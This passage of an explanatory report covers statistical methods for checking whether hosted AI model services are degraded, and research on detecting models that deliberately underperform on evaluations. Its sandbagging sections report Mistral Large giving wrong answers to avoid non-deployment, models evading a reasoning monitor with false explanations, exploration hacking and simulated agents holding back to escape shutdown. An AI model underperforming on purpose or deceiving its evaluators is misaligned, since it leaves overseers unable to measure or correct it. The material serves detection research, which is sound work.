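Many companies host the same open models. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent test questions to competing hosts of six such models. On a small test of multi-step mathematics, Llama 3.3 70B scored 40% at the worst of 11 hosts and 75% at the best. Chance may explain part of that gap, since the test was small. But in larger runs of 100 to 150 questions, one host of this model did about as well as the others on knowledge questions and far worse on multi-step reasoning. More expensive hosts were faster, but price was almost unrelated to accuracy.

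One reason for such differences is compression. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that a compressed model often keeps the name of the original. How much accuracy it loses depends on the method. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) compared compressed models with their originals on more than 20,000 questions. Storing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with 4 bits per number instead of 16 lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while a common 8-bit format caused no measurable loss. The 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B lost 39 points. Most of that loss probably came from a bug in the software that ran the model, since the loss was much smaller when the researchers spot-checked the same compressed model in other software.

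An inference engine is the software that loads a model and generates its answers. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on five engines and a reference implementation, keeping the weights, prompts, precision and hardware the same. On the mathematics test GSM8K, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.5% with the reference and 61.9% with the engine Ollama, a gap of 16.6 points. For Qwen3 4B, the gap between the best and worst engines on the same test was only 0.4 points.

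Two of Ollama's default settings explain most of the large gap. Ollama added an extra beginning-of-text marker and penalised the model for repeating words, which disrupts step-by-step reasoning. Removing the marker raised DeepSeek's score by 7.4 points, and removing the penalty raised it by 11.7. These gains add up to more than 16.6 points, so the two effects must overlap.

Smaller differences remained after the researchers corrected the defaults. Computers round each result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that replacing one component of a single engine changed the answer text for 39% to 55% of prompts. But a different answer may be just as good,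 and Pape and colleagues found that no such optimisation consistently raised or lowered scores.

Hosts also choose settings, such as how much text the model accepts, and decide where to send each request. A host can change its traffic rules to send some requests to another version of the model without changing any model file.

The evaluator's own copy can have the same faults. If it runs on an engine with a default setting that harms performance, a degraded service may look normal beside it. The evaluator should therefore check the copy's prompt format and settings, and run part of the test on a second engine, before using the copy to judge a hosted service.

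### Comparing answers without marking them

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a comparison that needs neither correct answers nor the service's token probabilities. The evaluator sends the same prompts to the service and the copy several times, at a temperature that lets the answers vary. The similarity of two answers to a prompt is the number of positions where they have the same token or character. The test then calculates a distance between the two sets of answers:

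distance = average similarity within the copy's answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If the service and the copy are the same model, answers from the two sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do, so the distance is close to zero. To check whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the evaluator can use a permutation test, which pools all the answers, repeatedly divides them at random into two groups, and recalculates the distance each time. The p-value is the share of these random divisions that give a distance at least as large as the original one.

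Suppose an evaluator asks the copy and the service the same yes-or-no question four times each. The copy answers yes, yes, yes, no, and the service answers yes, no, no, no. Two answers from the same source match half the time, and two from different sources match 37.5% of the time, so the distance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25. There are 70 ways to divide the eight answers into two groups of four, and 34 of them give a distance of at least 0.25, so the p-value is 49%, which is no evidence of a difference. If the copy had always said yes and the service always no, only 2 of the 70 divisions would have given a distance that large, for a p-value of 2.9%.

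Gao and colleagues tested the method on models they had compressed or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that identifies their text). With 25 prompts, about ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-positive rate, the median power was 77.4%. They calculated the p-values by repeatedly drawing two new sets of answers from the copy. A permutation test needs fewer answers but may have less power.

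In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models from nine companies, counting each model at each provider as one endpoint. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. With a false-positive rate of 1%, less than one such result would be expected by chance. The test flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both a 32-bit and a 16-bit copy, so a host was unlikely to fail just for using 16-bit precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The results are two years old, so they are poor evidence about these companies' services today.

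A flagged endpoint was not necessarily less accurate, because a service can word its answers differently and still be right just as often. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy.

If a reseller claims to offer a closed model, an evaluator can sometimes run the same test with the developer's official service in place of the copy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared three resellers with official services in this way. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 answered mathematics and science questions differently from OpenAI's. According to the study, passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts the evaluator tried.

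### Newer tests and vendor suites

A provider that recognises an audit could answer it with the full model and give everyone else a cheaper one. Repeating a prompt ten times makes an audit easy to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a comparison that avoids such patterns. The evaluator takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the copy, scores them all with the copy's token probabilities, and finds where the service's answer ranks. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. If the service's answers often rank near one end, it is probably running something else.

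*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) also removed most of the randomness from the comparison. An engine can choose each token by adding a separate random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each candidate's raw score and picking the highest total. If the service and the evaluator start their random number generators from the same seed, they add the same numbers and should nearly always choose the same token. In the paper's tests, they matched on more than 98% of tokens.

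The evaluator then runs the service's finished answer through the copy and calculates a gap for each token:

gap = highest total in the copy − the copy's total for the token the service chose

The gap is zero when they agree and small when rounding has changed the result of a near tie. The evaluator averages it over many tokens and compares the result with averages from setups known to be sound. This method detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Smaller changes were harder to detect. For one model, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was difficult to distinguish from the normal differences between two kinds of chip. The host has to use the agreed seed and sampling procedure, except at temperature zero, where the random numbers have no effect. An evaluator can therefore already use this method at temperature zero on any host of an open model.

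Some developers now publish tests for checking companies that host their models. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, released one for Kimi K2's use of tools. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the host's tool calls with those of Moonshot's official service. Karvonen and colleagues note that some hosts were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference. A low result can have a simple cause, such as an outdated chat template. After a developer used the test to debug Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular engine for running models, vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommended using versions of the model with updated templates.

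Moonshot released a broader suite with Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that wrong sampling settings had caused a significant share of the odd benchmark scores users reported, so the suite first checks that the host enforces the right settings. It then tests image reading, tool calls, software repair and long mathematical solutions, which can expose compression damage and memory faults that don't show up in short answers. Moonshot also published its own scores for three of the tests, including 98.4% on the mathematics competition AIME 2025, which a host's customer can use as a baseline on the first day. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Since most of the suite is public, a host could tune its service to pass.

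### Testing whether the service is less accurate

To find out whether a service does worse than the copy, the evaluator has to mark the answers. Suppose both answer the same 500 items:

| | Service right | Service wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Copy right | 307 | 28 |
| Copy wrong | 12 | 153 |

The copy scores 67.0% and the service 63.8%. Of the 500 items, the service alone fails 28 and the copy alone fails 12, so the service scores (28 − 12) / 500 = 3.2 percentage points lower.

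If the two were equally accurate, each of the 40 items on which they disagree would be equally likely to go either way. The statistician Quinn McNemar based a test on this idea in 1947:

z = (28 − 12) / √(28 + 12) = 16 / 6.3 = 2.5

A service as accurate as the copy would do this badly on the 40 items only about 0.8% of the time, so this result is good evidence that the service is less accurate on items of this kind.

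The same two scores would be weak evidence without the item-by-item results. If the service and the copy had answered different sets of 500 items, the standard error of the difference would be 3.0 points, because one set might have been harder. The z would be about 1.1, and equally accurate systems would produce a gap this large 14% of the time. When both answer the same items, a hard item lowers both scores, so its difficulty doesn't affect the difference. Only the 40 disagreements add noise, and the standard error falls to √40 / 500 = 1.3 points. With that much disagreement, the check can reliably detect a loss of about 3 points. A prediction from a model's other scores could reveal only losses of 17 points or more, however long the test.

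Kübler and colleagues recommend this paired test for compressed models. On about 20,000 questions, they found a statistically significant loss of only 0.3 points in Llama 3.3 70B after lowering the precision of its working memory.

They also measured how often marks change when nothing is wrong. When they reran Llama 3.1 8B with the same setup at temperature zero, 1.3% of the answers went from right to wrong or the reverse. Changing the engine or the hardware raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. Across all these reruns, the rates would mean 7 to 14 changed marks on 500 items. More changes than this suggest that something about the service is different, but do not show that it is worse. An 8-bit version of the model changed 8.7% of the marks but lost no accuracy, because it gained as many right answers as it lost. Another version changed 9.0% and lost 0.8 points of accuracy.

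An evaluator who plans to repeat the comparison can save money by dropping questions whose marks don't vary between runs. Kübler and colleagues ran their model ten times on 12,032 questions at a slightly raised temperature, and 5,604 questions received the same mark every time. The remaining 6,428 questions accounted for 2,116 of the 2,472 marks that changed when they compressed the model to 4 bits. The shortened test is useful for detecting a loss in accuracy, but it no longer measures the model's overall accuracy.

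A paired test can still miss a fault that affects few requests, as Anthropic's routing error did at first. The overall result may also not show a loss confined to one kind of task, so the evaluator should compare results for each kind separately and correct for the extra tests.

### Starting a record for a closed model

A result from the first day can become outdated within weeks. He et al. repeated their measurements after 13 and 43 days. The cheapest host that was both reliable and nearly as accurate as the best had changed in 4 of 17 comparable cases by the second round, and in 2 of 18 between the second and third. Most changes came from hosts' availability, but some came from a drop in quality.

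If the model is closed and there is no official service to compare against, the evaluator has to use the service's first answers as the baseline. The full answers are worth saving along with the scores because they can also serve as a response fingerprint. Pape and colleagues advise recording the provider, the exact model name, the date, all settings and any system fingerprint. A system fingerprint is a code that some providers attach to answers to identify the configuration that produced them.

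Frequent checks can be very cheap if the service returns token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the reply's first token. These probabilities vary slightly even when the service is unchanged, so the researchers compared the averages of neighbouring 24-hour periods. They raised an alarm only if the difference was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, but no provider confirmed any of them, so the number of false alarms is unknown. An hourly check of GPT-4.1 would cost about 14 cents a year, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on one large marketplace returned token probabilities.

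For the others, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, looked for prompts where the two most likely tokens are almost equally probable. They sent many short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and kept those that produced more than one answer. A small change to the model can make one token clearly more likely, so that the other answer stops appearing. For most of the commercial services they tested, they found enough prompts with fewer than 1,500 requests.

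Both methods detect a change in the model or the way it runs, but they don't show whether the change made it worse. To detect a loss of accuracy, the evaluator has to keep testing the model on marked items.

### A control chart that needs no history

A control chart plots repeated measurements and raises an alarm when they stray too far from normal. The usual kind takes its idea of normal from a long run of earlier measurements. In 1987, the statistician Douglas Hawkins described self-starting charts, which compare each new measurement with all those before it. For the nth test, the evaluator calculates:

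T = √((n − 1) / n) × (new score − mean of earlier scores) / standard deviation of earlier scores

The square root corrects for the uncertainty in a mean based on few scores. If nothing has changed and the scores follow a normal curve, T follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, a wider version of the normal curve used for small samples. The evaluator converts T to the z value that is equally improbable on a normal curve, so that early and late tests can be compared.

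A single z can miss a modest but lasting loss, so the chart adds up the evidence:

running total = previous total − z − 0.5, or 0 if the result is negative

Low scores have a negative z and raise the total, while the 0.5 stops ordinary fluctuations from building up. With an alarm at 4, a sound system causes a false alarm about once in 336 tests on average. Suppose an evaluator tests a closed model every week on the same items, and its accuracy drops after the sixth test:

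| Test | Score | Mean of earlier scores | Standard deviation of earlier scores | T | z | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 69% | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 70% | 70.0 | 1.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 72% | 70.0 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1.21 | 0 |
| 5 | 70% | 70.5 | 1.29 | −0.35 | −0.32 | 0 |
| 6 | 71% | 70.4 | 1.14 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 7 | 66% | 70.5 | 1.05 | −3.97 | −2.56 | 2.06 |
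| 8 | 66% | 69.9 | 1.95 | −1.85 | −1.58 | 3.14 |
| 9 | 65% | 69.4 | 2.26 | −1.82 | −1.59 | 4.23 |

On the seventh test, the score is 4.5 points below the earlier mean. T is −3.97, and the chance of a value this low is about 0.5%, which corresponds to a z of −2.56. The total rises to 2.56 − 0.5 = 2.06. Two more low scores take it past 4, so the chart raises an alarm on the third test after the drop.

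The low scores also reduce the mean and more than double the standard deviation, so the ninth score looks much less unusual than the seventh even though it is lower. If the model got worse gradually, the chart's mean would fall to reflect much of the loss before the total could build up.

### Checking as often as one likes

An evaluator who repeats an ordinary test every day and stops at the first significant result will eventually get a false alarm. Sequential tests avoid this problem. One way to build them is to treat the evidence as a series of fair bets.

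An evaluator can ask a closed model 500 items in the first week, then ask a few of them again each day, repeating each item only once. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1, multiplying it by 1.3 whenever a right answer has become wrong and by 0.7 whenever a wrong answer has become right. If the model hasn't changed, the two changes are equally likely, so the stake stays the same on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator checks.

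If 28 items end up worse and 12 better, as in the comparison with the copy, the stake is 1.3²⁸ × 0.7¹² = 21.5, which is enough to raise an alarm at the 5% level. The same results gave a p-value of 0.8% in the one-time test. The evidence is weaker here because the evaluator could stop on any day. The evaluator must choose the multipliers before seeing the results.

A conformal test martingale applies the same betting idea to any measurement, such as a weekly score or the length of an answer, without assuming a normal curve. It assumes only that if nothing has changed, every order of the measurements is equally likely. For each new score, the evaluator calculates p, the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at or below the new one. One common bet multiplies the stake by 0.5 / √p. A new score that is the lowest of 100 multiplies the stake by 5, and one in the middle multiplies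 it by about 0.7.

The conformal method makes fewer assumptions, so it needs more data. On the nine scores in the chart, this bet would leave a stake of about 0.08, and an alarm requires 20. The lowest of nine scores can multiply the stake by at most 1.5, whether it is one point below the others or thirty. The self-starting chart is therefore better for a few weekly scores that vary fairly regularly, and the conformal method is better for hundreds of measurements with an irregular spread.

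None of these methods can detect a loss that happened before the first test. If the provider had compressed the model a week before the evaluator began, the scores might have been 66%, 65%, 67% and 66% from the start, and the chart would look steady because the baseline already included the loss. The evaluator could discover the loss only by comparing those scores with outside evidence, such as the developer's published results or a score predicted from tests that predate the compression.

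## How do evaluators test whether a new model is holding back?

Evaluators test the model, change it in a way that can't teach it the subject, and then run the same test again. If a model scores 58% on a biology test before the change and 67% after it, the model probably already had the extra knowledge, and the first score understated its ability. This method needs no historical baseline because evaluators collect both scores in the same week.

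Evaluators can give the model a better prompt or better tools, make small random changes to its weights, or briefly train it on a few correct answers. They use the same questions before and after the change, so McNemar's paired test applies. If the change corrected 30 of the 200 biology answers and turned 12 others from right to wrong, z would be 2.8, and chance would produce a rise this large only about 0.3% of the time.

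If a change raises the model's score, that is good evidence that the first score was too low, but not that the model was holding back. Weak elicitation could also explain the low score, as it partly did for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard. To detect sandbagging, an evaluator therefore has to know how much the same change helps models that aren't holding back. If the score doesn't rise, the model may not be holding back, or the change may have failed to bring out the ability it was hiding.

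### Small random changes to the weights

Random damage should make a sound model worse. In a sandbagging model, it may break whatever is holding the score down before it breaks the ability underneath. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested this idea by adding a random number to each weight. They drew the numbers from a normal curve centred on zero and raised its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, because models became incoherent beyond that. They repeated the series five times with new random numbers and calculated:

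improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

Most of the models underperformed because a prompt told them to answer incorrectly. Others were password-locked, so they did badly unless the prompt contained a password. Here are some of the results:

| Model | Test | Ratio when performing normally | Ratio when underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | 1.07 | 1.18 |
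| Llama-3-8B | GSM8k (mathematics) | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Mistral 7B | WMDP | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Phi-3-medium | AI2 (school science) | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MMLU (many subjects) | 1.03 | 1.56 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, password-locked | GSM8k | 1.00 | 5.00 |

The ratio was higher for the underperforming version in every combination of model and test. A classifier given only the ratio distinguished the two versions with an average accuracy of 96%, even for models left out of its training.

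These models underperformed badly, which made them easier to detect. Phi-3-medium's tenfold improvement is possible only if it started below 10%. If noise brought the biology model from 58% back to 67%, its ratio would be 1.16, barely above Llama-3-8B's 1.14 when it was not holding back.

Picking the best score also inflates the ratio for sound models. A full test uses about 500 noisy versions of the model. If their scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best would be about 4.6 points above the average. A sound model at 58% would then appear to reach nearly 63%, giving a ratio of 1.08.

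Tice and colleagues also tested a model that had not been told to do badly. They told Mistral Large to do its best on 30 mathematics problems, but also showed it a developer's note warning that a model that did too well would not be deployed. It scored 66.6% and wrote in its reasoning that it was giving wrong answers to protect its deployment. Two of the noisy versions got all 30 right and no longer mentioned the note. When the note instead warned against doing poorly, the ratio was only 1.08. This is the most realistic result in the study, but it comes from one model and 30 problems. The researchers also caution that harder tasks, such as software engineering, may depend on more fragile skills that noise would destroy first.

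Later results have been weaker. Models prompted to underperform had typically shown a ratio of about 2. When Taylor and colleagues added noise to two models trained to sandbag, the average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models held back and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. Those ratios would raise a score of 58% to about 63% and 60%. The difference was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model.

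Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) added noise to four newer models that had been prompted to underperform (*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*). The noise raised three models' MMLU scores by 9 to 29 points and lowered the fourth's by about one. Noise can reveal a hidden ability, but a lack of improvement is only weak evidence that a model isn't holding back.

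### A blind trial of detection methods

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, set up auditing games in which the testers, unlike Tice and colleagues, did not know which models were underperforming. In each game, a red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of them sandbagging and three harmless. A blue team of about the same size had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests.

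The blue team was in much the same position as an evaluator without a historical baseline. It received the models and their current scores, but wasn't allowed to work out which public models they came from. It could compare them with one weaker model it knew to be harmless, Llama-3.1-8B. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to both sandbagging models and at most 50% to every harmless one.

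The red team put little effort into a practice game, and the blue team did fairly well. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the harmless ones. For the final game, the red team made the sandbagging harder to notice and gave some models odd habits to attract suspicion. The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, then another 80 in which it could also train the models.

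| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with many double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, switching languages as it reasoned | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a copy of the trusted weaker model with inert layers added | 95% | 95% |

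Before the blue team had training access, it judged one model correctly, and afterwards it judged two correctly. After the first phase, it recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. The rules rewarded extreme probabilities, so the team may have been less certain than the probabilities it reported, but its judgments were still mostly wrong.

Checks that relied only on outputs failed to detect models trained to imitate a weaker one, and they also cast suspicion on harmless models. An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% as suspiciously close to half. The team had expected Yew to be more capable, so it mistook ordinary weakness for pretence, although the trusted model would have made the same mistakes. An evaluator who expects too high a score could easily make the same error.

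Prompting misled the team most. The team tried solved examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses. Harmless models often gained as much as sandbagging ones, and different prompts helped different models, so the team couldn't use the trusted model to judge what a normal gain was. Trying so many prompts also makes false alarms more likely, just as running many tests does. Still, an eight-point gain led the team to correctly suspect that Oak was sandbagging.

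Linear probes provided the most useful evidence in the first phase. These are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The blue team trained them to distinguish a model told to play an honest character from one told to play a dishonest one. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests, but the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on those scores. The probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and failed to flag Oak.

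After the game, both teams tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can often interpret. Features related to errors and hedging were more prominent in the sandbagging models. But features could also be misleading, as in the ordinary Llama model that the sandbagging models were built from. Its most active feature during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, though it wasn't refusing anything.

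Reading a model's reasoning can work better when the model has to decide for itself whether to hold back, as Mistral Large did, but it is still unreliable. Cacioli cites earlier work in which frontier models held back and evaded a monitor of their reasoning in 16% to 36% of attempts, by inventing false explanations for their answers.

### Training on one correct demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team repeatedly trained the suspect model on a single transcript of a Claude model solving a task that the suspect had struggled with. The team tested the suspect at several stages of training and kept the stage with the largest gain. Cedar's scores rose above the level that its password unlocked, and they rose most on the tests where it had been holding back most, so the team raised its estimate for Cedar from 25% to 96%.

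The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on hacking challenges. When it did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, which the team believes would have been enough to show that Oak was sandbagging. But the password, which unlocked the ability Oak was hiding, raised its score by only 13 points. An evaluator who attributed the whole gain from training to sandbagging would therefore have greatly overestimated how much Oak was holding back.

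Models that weren't holding back improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, and the trusted Llama model gained 10 on a group of reasoning tasks. Most models rose to nearly 100% at noughts and crosses because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves from the demonstration. The demonstration taught them something new, so the gain was not evidence of hidden ability. Keeping only the best training stage probably inflated the other gains, just as picking the best noisy version does.

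A nine-point rise in the biology model's score after such training would thus be no more suspicious than Baobab's. The method removes underperformance better than it detects it, so the evaluator could still use the higher score as a better estimate of what the model can do. This is why Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train away possible sandbagging before they measure dangerous abilities, whether or not they can prove it was there.

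In *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary of the study for general readers, the AI Security Institute says detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. The institute adds that outside testers often don't get the access they would need to train a model.

For some models, the demonstration also has to come from the right kind of task. Training Cedar on one science question raised its score by 17 points on hacking challenges and by 41 points at noughts and crosses. But Oak held back more selectively: a demonstration from a reasoning test raised its score on that test by 7 points but didn't improve its hacking score. If the biology model withheld only what it knew about pathogens, a demonstration about plant cells might leave that knowledge hidden. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help and lowered most of their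 scores.

These results come from ten models and one blue team, and both sandbagging models in the final game started from the same Llama model. Password-locked models may also be easier to restore to full performance than a model that holds back without being trained to.

A developer can also compare the finished model with its checkpoints, the copies saved during training. Suppose the biology model's checkpoints scored 60%, 64% and then 67%, but the finished model scored 58% while its other scores kept rising. Either the last stage of training damaged its knowledge of biology, or the model learned to withhold it. A demonstration could help to distinguish the two, since one example is unlikely to restore lost knowledge across the whole subject. But if the model was already holding back at the first checkpoint, its scores could look steady.

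### Finding the parts that change

Noise disturbs the whole model, but the mechanism that holds back answers may depend on only a few parts. Niyigaba and colleagues looked for those parts among the attention heads, small components that carry information from one place in a text to another. They ran four models on the same 400 questions twice, once with a prompt to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer incorrectly.

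For each run, they recorded every head's output just before the answer and measured how strongly each pair of heads varied together from question to question. They counted the strongest 25% of pairs as links and sorted the heads into groups that worked closely together in honest runs. When the models underperformed, the heads had fewer links within their groups. In Mistral-24B, for example, the average head was linked within its group to 7.0% of all other heads when the model was honest and 5.9% when it wasn't. The figure dropped for all four models under each of four grouping methods. Rewording the honest prompt changed the figure by less than the smallest of these drops.

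The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. This recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off random heads, and it lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. They got much larger gains by training only those heads on a few correct demonstrations. The table compares this with other methods on MMLU, for models prompted to underperform. The fine-tuning uses LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights.

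| Model | No intervention | Five solved examples in the prompt | Noise | Fine-tuning | Training selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 16% | 33% | 65% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 73% | 56% | 57% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 51% | 46% | 60% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 20% | 41% | 74% | 77% |

The same prompt raised Qwen's score by 46 points and lowered Mistral's by 9, so an evaluator who had tried only that prompt would have detected that Qwen was holding back but not that Mistral was. Training on demonstrations helped all four models, though fine-tuning results varied a lot between runs.

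Fine-tuning was much less successful on two password-locked Mistral models, bringing their scores to between 18% and 39%, depending on the model and the type of fine-tuning. Training selected heads brought both to about 52%, and putting five solved examples in the prompt did about as well or better, at 58% and 51%. In the auditing games, a single demonstration restored the models that Taylor and colleagues built, but these results show that ordinary fine-tuning can leave a lot of ability hidden in other models. An evaluator should therefore try more than one method and keep the highest score that holds on new questions.

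Choosing the heads requires two runs that differ in how hard the model is trying. An evaluator can ask a new model for honest answers but can't be sure of getting them. If the model holds back in both runs, the comparison may miss the heads that matter.

### Can a model hide an ability that people can check?

None of the models in the auditing games had a plan for resisting training, but a model with goals of its own might have one. One hypothesis, known as "no sandbagging on checkable tasks", is that existing training methods can nearly always get even such a model to do a task, provided the model is capable of it and people can check whether it has done it. The hypothesis doesn't cover wildly superhuman models.

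Evaluators can check whether a model has broken into a test computer by storing a secret word on the machine. If the model reports the word, they know it got in, even if none of them could have done it. They can't check in this way whether a new research idea will succeed in ten years, so the hypothesis doesn't cover such judgments.

The main argument for using training to test whether a model is holding back is that the model already has the ability, so training only has to reward it for using what it knows. Holding back is also risky for the model, because evaluators who have a correct solution can train the model on it directly, and this might change the goals the model was trying to protect. The model would be safer holding back only on tasks for which nobody has a correct solution, but it may not know which tasks those are.

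The main objection concerns tasks for which evaluators have no demonstration. For these they have to use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts, so a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. Taylor and colleagues discuss this as exploration hacking. In an extreme case, a model could give a secret passphrase almost no chance of appearing in its answers, and evaluators who don't know the phrase couldn't train the model to produce it.

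A weaker version of the hypothesis covers only tasks that people can demonstrate themselves. The auditing games support this version, although the locked Mistral models show that a few demonstrations aren't always enough. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a model could perform well whenever it suspects it is being trained and go back to sandbagging elsewhere.

Critics have also questioned what it means for a model to be "capable" of a task. If it means that the model does the task after a little fine-tuning, the hypothesis is true by definition. One proposed fix is to call a model capable if about 1,000 good examples would be enough to get it to do the task, even if nobody has those examples. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that evaluators can get the model to do the task without them, given a large budget, such as 1% of the cost of the model's initial training.

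A developer could realistically do that for a few dangerous abilities but not for a thousand. Its best hope would be that training the model on ten of them removes a general habit of holding back. Training had this effect on Cedar but not on Oak.

### Scores that stay under a limit

An evaluator who can't change the model can judge it only by its scores. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a sequence of scores can distinguish sandbagging from incompetence. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain rewards.

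A simulated agent takes 50 tests of dangerous ability and scores between 0 and 90 points on each. Its goal is to earn points, but the evaluators shut it down if its total reaches a limit. If it stays below the limit, they release it and it can act freely for a further period. The agent is given these rules. Its best strategy is to hold back, starting sooner when the limit is stricter. With a limit of 1,000 points, it chose its most dangerous action for the first five to ten tests before switching to weaker ones.

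The evaluator compares how well two explanations fit the scores:

likelihood ratio = probability of the scores if sandbagging / probability of the scores if incompetent

In the simulation, an incompetent agent always chooses the safest action, which scores 0 points 95% of the time and each other possible score 1% of the time. The most dangerous action scores 90 points 75% of the time and 70 points 10% of the time. Suppose a sandbagging agent would choose the most dangerous action on the first two tests and the safest one after that, and the observed scores begin with 90 and 70. The likelihood ratio is (0.75 / 0.01) × (0.10 / 0.01) = 750, which is strong evidence of sandbagging. The other 48 tests don't change it, because both agents would act the same way on them.

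The check separated the two kinds of agent almost perfectly with a limit of 500 points, but with a limit of 100 it was almost useless if the agent expected even 100 steps of freedom after release. The stricter limit forces the agent to play safe nearly from the start, so its scores look like an incompetent agent's. Dyer and colleagues conclude that sandbagging is easier to detect if the agent doesn't know how strict the limit is or how long it will be free after release.

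The evidence for the check so far comes from theory and simulation, and Cacioli noted in April 2026 that it remained untested on real models. To apply it, an evaluator would need to know what an incompetent model's scores look like, and real models are rarely as simple as an agent that always chooses the same action. Dyer and colleagues also acknowledge that an advanced agent could anticipate the check and hold back less predictably. The check also wouldn't suit the private biology test if the evaluator asks each question in a separate conversation, because the model would have no running total to keep below a limit.

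## When do expected scores fail for new systems?

Expected scores are least reliable for new systems because the evaluator has few scores for the system, may know of no similar older model, and may not know how best to run it. If the expected score is too low, the evaluator will miss a real loss in performance, and if it is too high, a sound system will look degraded.

### A loss on every test

A prediction based on a system's other scores can't reveal a fault that lowers all of its scores equally. In the example below, the evaluator averages a model's lead over typical models on three public tests and adds the average to the typical biology score.

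| | Typical model | Sound model | 9 points lost on every test | 9 points lost in biology only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60% | 80% | 71% | 80% |
| Chemistry | 40% | 60% | 51% | 60% |
| Mathematics | 55% | 75% | 66% | 75% |
| Biology | 47% | 67% | 58% | 58% |
| Expected biology score | – | 67% | 58% | 67% |
| Biology residual | – | 0 | 0 | −9 points |

Both damaged models score 58% in biology, but the one that lost points on every test also has a smaller average lead, 11 points instead of 20. Its expected score therefore falls to match its actual score, and the residual disappears. A fault that affected biology and two of the three public tests would lower the expected score to 61%, so only part of the loss would show, as a residual of −3 points.

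BenchPress, the method of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, has the same weakness. It calculates a model's offset from the average of that model's known scores after rescaling, so a fault that lowers every rescaled score by the same amount lowers the offset by that amount too. The two factors can't correct for this, because they describe only how the scores differ from one another once the offsets are removed.

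The best remedy is evidence that the fault can't have affected, such as the training compute, scores from before the fault began, or a reference copy on separate hardware. If a closed model has been faulty since its release, the developer may be the only one with any of this evidence.

### Models ahead of the reference group

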